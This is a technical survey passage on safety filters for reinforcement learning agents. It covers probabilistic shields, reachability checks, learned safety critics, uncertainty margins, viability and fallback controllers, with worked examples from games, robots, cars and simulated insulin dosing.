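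Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man with an agent that used approximate Q-learning. The shield checked for collisions with ghosts up to ten steps ahead. During 300 training games in a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 84% of games with the shield and 4% without it. The shield raised the win rate from 4% to 40% with two ghosts and from 1% to 7% with three. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, but the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340. Jansen and colleagues explain that a ten-step shield cannot stop several ghosts from gradually surrounding the player.

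### From the risk of a step to the risk of an episode

The 5% threshold does not keep the robot's risk over a whole episode below 5%, because small risks accumulate. The robot may drive from square 2 onto the ramp any number of times, and after 100 trips with a 1.1% risk each, the chance of at least one fall is about 67%.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, proved a bound for absolute thresholds. If the agent starts in a safe state and never reaches one where the shield rejects every action, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most

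1 − (1 − λ)^n

where λ is the threshold. With λ = 0.001 and 200 steps, the bound is about 18%. To bring it down to 1%, the designer would need a threshold of about 1 in 20,000. Relative thresholds give no such bound, because even the safest action in a state may be very dangerous.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved that for any limit on total risk strictly between 0 and 1, there are systems in which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged.

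Their argument is roughly as follows. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and an action that always ends in failure, and the probability of failure must not exceed 50%. A policy that chooses the bad action in only one room meets this limit, while a policy that chooses it in both always fails. When the agent chooses the bad action in the first room, the shield cannot observe what it would have done in the second. Blocking the action may therefore interfere with a safe policy, but if the shield allows the bad action in both rooms, the agent can fail every time.

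A shield can still enforce the limit by deciding in advance where to allow risk, for example only in the first room. Heck and colleagues built such shields from logs of an agent's choices, adding a choice to the allowed set only if the riskiest policy the shield would then permit still met the limit. In one test, an agent managed a battery-powered device with a 1% limit on the probability of failure. A relative shield, which allowed actions within a fixed margin of the lowest risk, allowed every action, and the probability of failure was 47.9%. The shield built from logs kept it at 1% and allowed 79% of actions, only slightly more than the 77% allowed by a shield that permitted no risk. The difference was much larger in other tests.

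These shields usually need a record of what the agent has done, because an action may be acceptable only if the agent took few risks earlier. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the problem as finding the highest-reward policy whose total probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most p. It notes that the best such policy may have to depend on more than the current state.

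### The MiniGrid toolkit

Shields have been hard to use because most tools for computing them do not connect to the Python libraries that reinforcement learning researchers use. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) introduces TempestPy, a Python library intended to address this, and MiniGridSafe, an extension of the popular grid-world collection MiniGrid. MiniGridSafe adds slippery floors and moving adversaries, and automatically generates the formal model of each grid.

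TempestPy computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training. The user then chooses an absolute risk threshold and can change it without repeating the calculation. The library can use the resulting shield to mask unsafe actions or replace unsafe choices.

In one test, an agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping north or south depending on the tile's tilt. Pranger and Könighofer compared agents using shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 with an unshielded agent, averaging five training runs for each. With either threshold, the agent earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

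In another test, an adversary patrolled the grid. The threshold was 0, and the shield assumed that the adversary would always make the move that was worst for the agent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and avoided the adversary, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it reliably.

Both tests trained the agent with PPO, which adjusts action probabilities directly instead of choosing the action with the highest Q-value, so the learning curves are only indirect evidence about value-based agents. The masks would work equally well with a DQN, since the risks depend on the model, not the learner. The toolkit is currently limited to small grids because it lists every state individually.

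### Reachability analysis for continuous states

A car's distance and speed can take any value within a range, so a program cannot list every state. Reachability analysis instead computes the set of states that an action could lead to, allowing for every disturbance within assumed limits. The action passes if this set lies entirely inside a control invariant set, a region where the system can always remain safe.

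Suppose a car is 21 metres from a wall and travelling at 10 metres per second. Its brakes can always slow it by at least 5 metres per second each second, so from speed v it can stop within v²/10 metres. The control invariant set contains every combination of distance and speed in which the distance is at least v²/10.

The agent is choosing what to do for the next second. If the car coasts, drag slows it by between 0 and 1 metre per second. It will then be at least 11 metres from the wall and travelling at no more than 10 metres per second. It needs at most 10 metres to stop from that speed, so coasting passes. If it accelerates to 12 metres per second, it will be 10 metres from the wall and need 14.4 metres to stop, so accelerating fails.

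The same example shows how a false rejection occurs. From 19.7 metres, a car that coasts without drag ends up 9.7 metres from the wall and needs 10 metres to stop, so the check rejects coasting. If the wind in fact always slows the car by 1 metre per second, it ends up 10.2 metres away and needs only 8.1 metres to stop.

In systems with more variables, the program needs a compact way to describe the sets. For a simulated quadrotor with six state variables, Krasowski and colleagues described the control invariant set by flat boundaries, written Cs ≤ q, where s is the state and each row of the matrix C gives one boundary. They represented the reachable states as a zonotope, a symmetric shape with centre c whose extent in each direction comes from the columns of a matrix G. The action passes if

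Cc + |CG| 1 ≤ q

where 1 is a column of ones and the bars turn every entry positive. The left side gives the furthest that the zonotope extends towards each boundary, so this one comparison covers infinitely many states.

Another method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, computes the safe region by assuming the disturbance is always the worst possible. It can handle regions of any shape, whereas set-based methods like the zonotope check only work with certain shapes.

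### What the checks cost

Checking every candidate separately takes computation proportional to the number of candidates. A value-based agent can often do fewer checks by going through the candidates from highest Q-value to lowest and stopping at the first that passes. If half the candidates are safe and safety is unrelated to value, this takes about two checks on average, however long the list is. During random exploration, the agent can instead check candidates in random order until one passes.

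Building the shield or the control invariant set is usually the harder part, because the number of states multiplies with each new variable. With 100 values per variable, four variables give 100 million states. Krasowski and colleagues report that Hamilton-Jacobi analysis becomes infeasible beyond about four state variables. For most ways of representing sets, the computation needed for set-based reachability grows only polynomially with the number of variables. But converting the control invariant set into flat boundaries, as in the quadrotor check, required too much computation for larger systems.

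Leaving out details that don't affect safety can make a large problem manageable. A full model of Jansen and colleagues' Pac-Man example has about 10^50 states, mostly because it records which dots remain. Collisions with ghosts don't depend on the dots, and a model that omits the dots has about 10^12 states. Jansen and colleagues reduced the work further by looking only ten steps ahead and analysing each ghost separately. Even so, the largest maze required about 269,000 runs of the model checker and took 5.5 hours on one processor core. For comparison, Heck and colleagues computed the lowest risks for a drone model with 87,000 states in under a second.

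### When the model is wrong

All these guarantees apply to the model, and they hold for the real system only if the model covers everything the system can do. Suppose the valve in the water tank can let in 3 litres per second instead of the 2 assumed in the model. The shield still allows the agent to open the valve at 93 litres, and the tank could receive 9 litres over the next three seconds and overflow.

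The shield may also stop working after such an error. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield only has to win against environments that follow the model. Once the system does something the model rules out, the game counts as won and the shield no longer blocks any action.

Designers can compare the model with recordings of the real system, as Krasowski and colleagues suggest, and widen the range of disturbances it assumes until it covers all the recorded behaviour. This comparison can reveal errors in the model, but it cannot rule out behaviour that the recordings don't contain. Some filters also compare each new transition with the model while the system is running.

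Probabilistic shields can fail even if the model includes every possible outcome, because the probabilities may be wrong. If the robot on the ramp slides 20% of the time instead of 10%, the risk of going right from square 2 rises from 1.1% to 4.8%. A shield with a 2% threshold that uses the 10% estimate would still allow that action.

One remedy is to estimate a range for each probability and assume the worst value in it. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute these ranges from logs using a standard statistical bound. After N observations of an action in a state, the margin on either side of the estimated probability is

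√( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

where δ is the accepted chance that the true probability lies outside the range. With δ = 1%, the margin is 16 percentage points after 100 observations and 1.6 after 10,000. To cover the whole model, the designer must divide the accepted error among all its transitions, which makes each range wider. The method also assumes that the designer already knows which transitions are possible.

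A wide range of possible risk makes a shield stricter if it assumes the worst. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that adapts as a Q-learning agent collects data. It gives the example of an action with a risk between 10% and 30% when the limit is 20%. A shield that assumes the worst rejects the action, while an optimistic shield accepts it.

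### When the agent misreads the state

A correct model does not help if the filter looks up the wrong state. If a camera reports that the robot is in square 1 when it is in square 2, a shield that allows no risk will pass "right" and the robot will drive onto the ramp.

Scarbro and colleagues therefore have the perception system report a set of possible states instead of one. The shield passes an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. If the camera cannot distinguish squares 1 and 2, the shield passes only "left" and "stay". They size the sets using conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples so that each set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. In a simulation of an aircraft steering along a taxiway by camera, this shield could reduce the probability of reaching an unsafe state compared with one that assumed perfect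 perception.

At 95%, the set would still miss the true state about 10 times in 200 steps. The 95% figure also assumes that the images seen in operation resemble the labelled examples. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, point out that the agent's behaviour can break this assumption. For example, if the agent spends more time near the edge of a runway than the aircraft in the labelled examples did, more of its images will come from there, where the camera may be less reliable.

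The alternative estimates the camera's error rates separately for each true state, so the rates stay valid even if the robot visits some states more often. Because the data are limited, it uses a range for each rate. The shield then tracks every probability distribution over the robot's location that is consistent with these ranges and with the robot's past actions and observations. An action passes if its probability of being acceptable is above a threshold under all of these distributions.

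Suppose the camera reports square 1, and the probability that the robot is in square 2 is between 2% and 8%. Going right is acceptable only in square 1, so the probability that it is acceptable is between 92% and 98%. With a threshold of 95%, the shield rejects the move because this probability could be as low as 92%.

In four simulated tasks, this approach and its variants improved safety over existing methods. The version with a guarantee was too slow for the largest models, and a faster version that samples possible locations does not have the same guarantee. Both depend on the true error rates staying within the estimated ranges. The rates may fall outside those ranges if the examples came from clear days and the aircraft is taxiing in fog.

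## Checking candidates with a learned estimate of risk

Many systems are too complicated to model well enough for a shield. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, studied one such system, a soft silicone limb that bends when an electric current heats the metal coils attached to it. The coils cool slowly, the silicone stretches, and the best model the team could train from recorded movements was typically off by about 15 degrees. The limb had to stay within 30 degrees of vertical, so a shield that left a margin for that error would have rejected much of the permitted range.

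Recognising a failure is usually easier than modelling what leads up to it. A program can detect that the limb has crossed its boundary or that a robot has fallen. A safety critic, normally a neural network, learns from these signals which actions tend to end in failure. It estimates the future risk of each candidate action, and the filter allows only those with an estimate below a threshold.

### The risk recursion

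An agent can fail in two ways: the current action causes a failure at once, or the agent survives this step and fails later. The critic gives an immediate failure a risk of 1. Otherwise, it uses the risk of what follows, multiplied by a safety discount γₛ between 0 and 1. Averaging over the possible outcomes gives

risk(s, a) = E[ c + (1 − c) × γₛ × risk(s′, a′) ]

where c is 1 if the action leads straight to a failure and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the agent's action there. With γₛ = 1, this is the probability of ever failing.

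The recursion has the same form as the Bellman equation, so the agent can learn the risk estimate from experience in the same way it learns action values. After each step, it moves the estimate for (s, a) towards 1 if the step ended in failure, and towards γₛ × risk(s′, a′) otherwise. Unlike a probabilistic shield, this method needs no transition probabilities.

Suppose a robot has to cross two slippery tiles beside a pit. It falls from the first tile 20% of the time and from the second 50% of the time, and the floor beyond is safe. The estimated risk at the second tile is 0.5, so at the first it is 0.2 + 0.8 × γₛ × 0.5. This equals 60%, the true probability of a fall, when γₛ = 1, but only 48% when γₛ = 0.7.

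The estimate also depends on how the agent behaves after the first action. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to be Safe* that a critic trained on data from an early, unsafe policy can rate even a safe action as dangerous because unsafe actions followed it. They therefore collect the critic's training data with a policy that the critic already restricts.

### What the discount hides

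A safety discount below 1 makes later dangers count for less. If the robot meets the two tiles in the opposite order, the chance of a fall is still 60%, but the critic's estimate with γₛ = 0.7 rises from 48% to 57% because the more dangerous tile comes first.

The effect is much larger over many steps. The car in the earlier example travels at 10 metres per second and can slow by 5 metres per second each second. At 9.9 metres from the wall, it will crash after 1.8 seconds even under full braking. If it makes ten decisions per second, the crash comes at the 18th decision. With γₛ = 0.7, the estimated risk is 0.7^17, or about 0.2%, while γₛ = 0.99 would give 84%. At the lower value and a threshold of 10%, the filter passes every action until the crash is seven decisions away, long after it became too late to stop.

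Designers still use a discount factor because it limits how far back a failure affects the estimates. It also shrinks the errors carried over from the critic's estimates of later states. A low discount factor is reasonable if the agent can escape danger within a few steps, but a heavy vehicle needs a longer horizon.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, use a recursion that does not add up discounted risks. Their critic estimates the worst harm that lies ahead if the agent behaves as safely as possible after the current action:

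harm(s, a) = max( h(s), min harm(s′, a′) )

Here h(s) is positive in unsafe states and grows with the severity of the violation, and the minimum is over the next actions. Because of the maximum, a distant violation counts at full size in the current value. But their training procedure still includes a discount, which is one reason they treat the learned values as estimates and not as a formal certificate.

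### Why a critic needs examples of failure

If the training data contain no failures, c is 0 in every transition, and a critic that returns 0 for every action satisfies the recursion. That critic passes every action, and more data without failures would not correct it.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, 2020) accept that an agent starting with only a failure signal must fail a few times. The designer can reduce the number of failures by supplying examples from other sources. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest simulation, slow movement, practice with a person present, and records of past accidents. People can also label states by hand. When Bharadhwaj and colleagues gave a simulated car 1,000 labelled transitions before training, it failed much less often while learning to avoid traps.

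Each substitute has limitations. Accident records omit accidents that could happen but haven't yet, and a simulator may misplace the boundary between safe and unsafe actions. Hand labels can mark a state as unsafe, but the critic still has to learn which earlier actions make that state unavoidable.

A critic can also lose what it has learned, because recent data consist almost entirely of safe steps as the filter improves. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep old unsafe and near-boundary transitions in a large replay buffer.

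When the critic wrongly rejects a safe action, the error is also hard to correct, because the agent does not take the action and so gets no evidence that it is safe. Srinivasan and colleagues found that early in training their critic was so pessimistic that it rejected most of the safe actions that would have increased the reward.

### Learning risk where failure is cheap

Srinivasan and colleagues call their method SQRL, short for "safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning". The agent first practises an easier task in a setting where failures are tolerable, and the critic learns from these failures. The agent then learns a harder task while the critic filters out actions it estimates to be too risky.

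The practice phase lasted 50,000 steps for a simple navigation task, 500,000 for a four-legged robot and a million for a robotic hand. During practice, the agent favoured actions whose estimated risk was just below the threshold, because it learned most from these about where the boundary lay.

In the second phase, a decision works as follows.

1. Draw several candidate actions from the policy.
2. Remove those whose estimated risk is above the threshold, normally 0.1.
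3. Pick one of the rest at random, favouring those the policy considers more likely.

SQRL was built on soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous actions that trains a network to propose actions and keeps them varied. A value-based agent could use the same filter but, in place of the third step, choose an action by its Q-value.

The method's recursion differs slightly from the one above because it assigns the failure to the unsafe state rather than the action that led there. An action that fails immediately therefore scores γₛ instead of 1. With the default discount of 0.7, a crash certain to happen on the seventh action scores 0.7^7, or about 8%, which is below the 10% threshold and so is allowed.

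All the tests were in simulation:

- **Navigation.** The agent could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer route around them. It fell in about 1% of the time while learning. In a separate test, a threshold of 0.05 led it to take the long way round, while a threshold of 0.2 led it over the bridge.
- **Walking.** The four-legged robot practised at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, compared with roughly three times as often without the critic. It also learned faster and more steadily.
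- **Turning a cube.** The robotic hand dropped the cube less often than with any other method tested, but the agent without a critic performed the task better.

In each case the second task closely resembled the first. For example, the robot had to run a third faster, and the hand had to turn the cube 50% farther. The results are good evidence that a critic can carry over to a harder version of a familiar task, but the experiments didn't test it on new kinds of failure.

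### Overestimating risk on purpose

The critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues needs no practice phase. It learns during the task itself, and to compensate for its early ignorance, it deliberately overestimates risk. Training minimizes

α × ( mean risk of recorded actions − mean risk of the policy's actions ) + ½ × ( estimate − target )²

The first term lowers the risk estimate for actions in the records and raises it for actions the current policy would choose. These effects cancel for actions that are equally common in the records and under the policy, while the estimate rises for actions that the policy favours but has rarely tried. The second term is the ordinary error between the estimate and its recursive target, averaged over the records.

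If the estimates are stored in a table, the minimum can be worked out exactly:

estimate = target + α × ( π(a) / d(a) − 1 )

where π(a) is the policy's probability of choosing the action and d(a) is the action's share of the records in that state. Suppose α = 0.1 and the target is a risk of 5%. If the policy chooses an action 40% of the time and it makes up 20% of the records, the estimate rises to 15%. If the policy chooses it only 10% of the time, the estimate falls to 0. The critic therefore overestimates risk on average over the policy's choices, but it can underestimate the risk of a particular action. This matters for a filter, which compares individual actions with a threshold.

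At each decision, the agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy and executes the passing action with the lowest estimated risk. Reward therefore affects the choice only through the policy's proposals. The threshold changes during training:

threshold = (1 − γ) × ( χ − recent failure rate )

Here χ is the highest acceptable probability of failure per episode. With γ = 0.99, χ = 5% and a recent failure rate of 3%, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent failure rate is above χ, the threshold is negative and the agent takes the least risky action it has drawn.

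The experiments covered five simulated tasks, including steering a car around traps, pushing a block with a robot arm, and walking on four legs. The method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods and achieved comparable or better task reward. A stricter limit led to fewer failures but slower learning.

Even with χ = 0, the agents failed many times early in training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute this mainly to the critic's errors at that stage. The failure rate dropped below the chosen limits after about 500 episodes, which would be too late for a system where even one failure is unacceptable.

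### A penalty that discounting cannot shrink

The filter of Sue and colleagues learns an ordinary Q-function for a special safety reward. It deals with the discount by making the penalty for failure grow over time. The safety reward at step t is

- between 0 and 1 while the system stays out of the unsafe region, and higher the further away it is,
- −1 / ( γ^t × (1 − γ) ) when the system enters the unsafe region,
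- −1 inside the unsafe region.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the system is certain to fail at step 20. It can collect at most 8.8 in discounted reward before then. A fixed penalty of 10 would shrink to 1.2 after discounting, so a state that leads to certain failure could still have a value as high as 7.6. The growing penalty is about 82 at step 20, which discounts to 10, so the value is at most −1.2.

With the exact Q-function, the safety value is positive in states from which the system can stay safe and negative in states from which failure is inevitable. The filter executes the task policy's action if that action's safety value is above a threshold, which in theory is 0. Otherwise, it executes the action with the highest safety value. This method, called action replacement, works with any task policy because the safety values don't depend on the task.

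In practice, the learned values were not accurate enough for a threshold of 0. In a simulation of a car that had to drive around an obstacle, a parameter search gave a threshold of 67.38. The table gives averages over ten training runs, each tested on 100 episodes.

| Method | Average return | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 46.4 | 1.7% |
| Risk-sensitive policy optimization | 13.4 | 85.5% |
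| Filter | 7.1 | 100% |
| Lagrangian relaxation (an adjustable penalty) | 2.8 | 100% |
| Large fixed penalty | −2.1 | 100% |

The filter had the highest return of the three methods with no violations, but less than a sixth of the unconstrained agent's return. It also prevented every violation when the task policy chose actions at random. With a task policy trained by PPO, 98.8% of episodes were safe.

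For the soft limb, Sue and colleagues trained a DQN in a simulator built from the recorded movements. The DQN scored four actions, each bending the limb in a different diagonal direction. On the real limb, the filter had to override a fixed sequence of movements that would have taken the limb outside the boundary. It succeeded, but only with the threshold raised to 90, which made it very conservative. A higher threshold can compensate for a poor simulator, but it also makes the filter reject many safe actions.

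### Using risk to adjust the Q-value

*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses estimated risk both to remove candidate actions and to adjust the Q-values of those that remain. The method suits systems the agent can only partly observe. For example, an insulin controller receives glucose readings but cannot observe how much of the last meal the patient has yet to absorb.

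The agent summarizes its recent observations and actions, and a network predicts the risk ρ that each candidate will cause a violation in the near future. Several other networks estimate the candidate's Q-value. If Q⁺ is the highest of these estimates and Q⁻ the lowest, the adjusted value is

Q_gate = (1 − ρ) × Q⁺ + ρ × Q⁻

The agent removes every candidate with ρ above 0.25 and picks the remaining one with the highest Q_gate. Suppose the value estimates for one dose of insulin range from 4 to 10 and its risk is 20%, while those for another range from 7 to 9 and its risk is 5%. Their Q_gate values are 8.8 and 8.9, so the agent picks the second dose even though the first has the higher optimistic estimate. The agent would remove a third dose with a risk of 30%, whatever its value.

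Liu and colleagues trained controllers on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes and tested them over the following 14 days, with a new decision every three minutes. The gated controller kept adults' glucose in the target range 82.0% of the time, compared with 80.4% for a conventional controller and 77.3% for PPO. For adolescents, the figures were 71.6%, 66.6% and 65.7%.

High glucose also reduces time in range, but the immediate danger of insulin is low glucose. Adults spent 4.2% of the time below the range with the gated controller, compared with 2.2% with ordinary PPO and 1.9% with two safety-oriented learning methods. The gated controller was the best overall compromise, but it was not the safest by this measure. Fixed rules in the tests also withheld insulin when glucose was low or falling, so the results are not due to the learned risk estimate alone.

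In two navigation tasks, the gate reduced average safety cost by 66% and 62% compared with PPO, but it also cut the reward by more than half.

On 98.1% of steps, the risk predictor and a later check agreed on whether risk exceeded the limit. The check applied the same risk formula to the actual next glucose reading, so it did not test whether the formula was a good measure of danger. Predicted risk exceeded the limit on 47.6% of steps, and risk calculated from the actual reading exceeded it on 49.3%. These figures imply that about 1.8% of steps were false acceptances and 0.1% were false rejections. At 480 decisions a day, there would be eight or nine false acceptances daily.

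### Learning the mask itself

Sometimes the designer knows the rules for safe actions, but the agent can't tell from its observations whether they apply. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) uses Sudoku puzzles presented as images. The agent may write a 1 in a cell only if no other cell in the same row or column already contains a 1, and to check this it must first read the image.

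This method learns to translate an image into a list of true and false facts, such as "the top left cell contains a 1". A neural network sets the probability of each list, and a logical circuit gives zero probability to any list that contradicts itself, for example by putting two numbers in one cell. The probability P that an action is allowed is the total probability of the lists that satisfy the rule for that action.

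Nobody has to label the individual facts. After each move, the agent receives a label y, which is 1 if the states before and after the move both obey the constraints and 0 otherwise. Training minimizes

−[ y × log P + (1 − y) × log(1 − P) ]

which raises P for moves that turned out to be allowed and lowers it for those that did not. When choosing an action, the agent takes the single most probable list of facts and masks every action whose rule fails under it.

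On four tasks, the method learned more efficiently than all the alternatives tested and substantially reduced violations during training. Han and colleagues trained it with PPO, but a value-based agent could use the same mask.

The mask does not account for uncertainty in the translation. If the network assigns a cell a 55% probability of being empty and a 45% probability of containing a 1, the mask treats the cell as empty. The labels also cover only the state immediately after the action, so the method suits rules about individual moves better than dangers that develop over many steps.

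### Adding a margin for uncertainty

A critic's estimate is less reliable for situations that are rare in its training data. One way to detect this is to train an ensemble, a group of networks that start from different random weights and may also receive different samples of the data. Their estimates tend to differ more where data are scarce.

The filter can then require that the predicted cost plus a multiple of its uncertainty stay below the limit:

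μ(s, a) + κ × σ(s, a) ≤ limit

Here μ is the mean of the networks' predictions, σ is their standard deviation, and κ sets the degree of caution. The cost can be a risk of failure or any other quantity with a limit, such as the water temperature in a cooling plant.

Suppose the limit is a 5% risk, κ = 2, and five networks assess two actions:

| Action | Predictions | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean + 2 × deviation |
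|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2%, 3%, 3%, 3%, 4% | 3% | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| B | 0%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 10% | 3% | 3.6% | 10.2% |

Both actions have the same mean, but only A passes. As the agent collects more data on similar situations, the predictions for B should move closer together, and the filter may then accept it. A fixed margin, such as the one Zhang and colleagues add to their critic's output, does not shrink with more data.

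The rule works only if disagreement among the networks reflects their actual error. Networks with the same design and similar data can make the same mistake. If none of them has trained on a failure, they may all predict a risk of 0, and a larger κ would not help because the standard deviation would also be 0.

Ensembles also performed worse than deliberate overestimation in one direct comparison. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested a safety critic made of 20 networks, which eventually brought failures close to zero, but their own critic, which overestimates risk, did so much earlier in training. The ensemble in Liu and colleagues' gate estimates reward rather than risk, so disagreement among its networks does not measure errors in the predicted risk.

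### What the proofs assume

Srinivasan and colleagues proved that their filter keeps the discounted probability of failure below the threshold, but they did not require the proof's assumptions to hold in their experiments. The assumptions are demanding:

- The critic is exact for every state and action the agent has experienced.
- The practice data cover everything the agent later encounters.
- Any action that can cause an immediate failure does so with a probability above the threshold.
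- Every state short of failure has an action that might lead to another such state.

With a threshold of 10%, the third assumption rules out an action that crashes 5% of the time. The fourth rules out the car near the wall, which eventually reaches a point where no action can prevent the crash. Because the result concerns the discounted probability, it allows a crash that is certain to happen, if it is far enough in the future.

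The proof by Bharadhwaj and colleagues allows for errors. It states that, with high probability, the chance of failure after each policy update is at most

χ + ζ − Δ / (1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

where ζ is the error in measuring the recent failure rate, Δ is the average overestimation by the critic, δ limits how much the policy may change in one update, and ε measures how far the new policy's risk can depart from the old one's in any state. The only general limit they give for ε is 2. With their experimental settings of γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is then about 2,800, which is no limit at all on a probability. To cancel it, the critic would have to overestimate risk by about 28, yet its output cannot exceed 1. The bound is informative only if ε is in fact tiny, so the evidence for this method is mainly its measured failure rate.

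Sue and colleagues proved that their filter never leaves the safe region if it uses the exact Q-function and the system is deterministic. They say that the guarantee does not hold for a learned approximation. The thresholds of 67.38 and 90 show how far the learned values were from the exact ones.

Liu and colleagues proved that if the risk gate's predictor has an error of at most e for every state and action, and at least one candidate passes the gate, the true risk of the chosen action is at most the threshold plus e. If e is 5 percentage points, a threshold of 25% allows a true risk of up to 30% at a single step, and these risks accumulate over an episode.

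The bound on the critic's error must hold for every state and action. A low average error is not enough, because an agent that takes the highest-valued candidate that passes the check will tend to choose dangerous actions whose risk the critic has underestimated. Ordinary test data can measure the average error but cannot establish the largest error.

Measurements can still support a claim of safety under the conditions tested. The filter of Sue and colleagues had no violations in 1,000 simulated car episodes with its own task policy. If the episodes are independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true failure rate is about 0.3%. Zhang and colleagues report a 99.95% safety rate for a simulated humanoid robot that had to keep clear of a protected region while walking. The robot kept 97% of the reward it earned without a filter. They too proved their main result for a perfect filter,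 and state that this result does not guarantee that the learned filter is safe.

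## What happens when no candidate passes

Sometimes the filter rejects every action on the list, and the agent still has to do something. Whether a fallback action can keep the system safe depends on how far ahead the filter checked when screening earlier actions.

### Why checking the next state is not enough

Suppose a car is 40 metres from a wall and travelling at 20 m/s. Once a second, the agent chooses between coasting and braking at 4 m/s². The filter rejects an action only if the car would hit the wall within the next second.

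If the agent brakes, the car is 22 metres from the wall after one second, travelling at 16 m/s. After two seconds, it is 8 metres away at 12 m/s. Braking for a third second would take another 10 metres, so the filter rejects both actions, and the car crashes whichever one the agent chooses. The filter passed braking twice even though the available actions could no longer prevent the crash.

Looking further ahead reveals the danger sooner. The table shows how far from the wall the car must be when moving at 20 m/s to avoid hitting it within a given time if it brakes at 4 m/s².

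| Seconds without a crash | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18 m |
| 2 | 32 m |
| 3 | 42 m |
| 4 | 48 m |
| 5 or more | 50 m |

The set of acceptable states shrinks as the filter looks further ahead, until only the viable states remain. In this example, the set stops shrinking at a horizon of five seconds, when the car comes to rest. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same property to learn viable states from recorded data, extending the horizon one step at a time.

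In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) compared two filters on a simulated robot arm, with 600 episodes for each. Without a filter, 18% of episodes had a collision. A one-step collision check reduced this to 11%. A fuller check, which also required that the robot could stop safely after each action, reduced it to 4%. The fuller check included other tests, such as joint limits and stability, so the stopping requirement may not explain the whole difference. It also left the robot stuck more often, in 17% of episodes instead of 14%.

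### Viability depends on the list

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, ignoring reaction time. If the car can brake at 8 m/s², it needs 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If the hardest braking on the agent's list is 4 m/s², the agent needs 50 metres to stop it. When the car is between 25 and 50 metres from a wall at that speed, full braking would prevent a collision, but no braking action on the agent's list would.

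Viability therefore has to be defined relative to the candidate set. Let A(s) be the list of actions available in state s. The viable set V is the largest set of safe states in which

for every s in V, some action in A(s) leads only to states in V.

Removing an action from the list can shrink V but never enlarge it. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr, et al., 2019) illustrates viability with a spaceship that hovers above the ground and has two levels of thrust. Gravity gets stronger as the ship descends. In the lowest state above the ground, the ship can no longer avoid a crash. In the next state up, exactly one action avoids a crash. If the designer leaves that action off the list, this state is no longer viable either.

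Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, dealt with the same problem in miniature race cars. Their planner builds short routes from a finite list of segments, each with a constant speed and rate of turn. An earlier version discarded routes that left the track and chose the remaining route that made the most progress. That route often ended in a state from which every continuation left the track, such as entering a bend too fast. Liniger and Lygeros therefore computed the viable states for this list of segments and kept only routes that stayed within them. This also left fewer routes to examine while the car was moving.

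### Why the agent stays safe

Suppose the filter accepts an action only if every state it can lead to is in V. An agent that starts in V then stays safe, by induction:

1. **Start.** The first state is in V, so it is safe and has at least one accepted action.
2. **Step.** Suppose the state at step t is in V. It has an accepted action, and the agent takes one. Every state this action can lead to is in V, so the state at step t + 1 is in V.

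The agent is therefore in V at every step, so it is always safe and always has an accepted action. The filter does not have to find all of V, because the same argument works for any smaller set with the same property. Krasowski and colleagues treat this result as the basis of all provably safe methods. They add that if an episode has a fixed end, the last state only has to be safe, since the agent takes no further action.

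The proof assumes that the model is correct, that the agent reads the state correctly, and that the accepted action is still on the list when the agent arrives. A fixed list meets the last condition, but a list drawn at random for each decision may contain no safe action even in a state that has many. The earlier calculation from the share of safe proposals gives the probability of this.

One remedy is to include the same verified fallback in every candidate list. Another is to keep a plan in reserve. Krasowski and colleagues describe some filters that search at every step for a sequence of actions ending in a region where the system can stay safe indefinitely. If the search fails, the system keeps following the previous plan until it reaches that region or a later search succeeds.

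### Comparing the fallbacks

The table compares five common fallbacks. "Guarantee" means that the system never enters an unsafe state if the model is correct.

| Fallback | What it needs | Does it preserve the guarantee? |
|---|---|---|
| Verified backup controller | Proof that the backup is safe from every state where it may take over | Yes |
| Random verified action | At least one verified action outside the rejected list, and time to find it | Yes, if one exists |
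| Lowest predicted risk | A risk estimate for every candidate | No |
| Fresh sampling | Time, and proposals that include safe actions | Only if a new candidate passes in time |
| Older control system | A working controller or a human operator | Only if it is verified for the states it takes over in |

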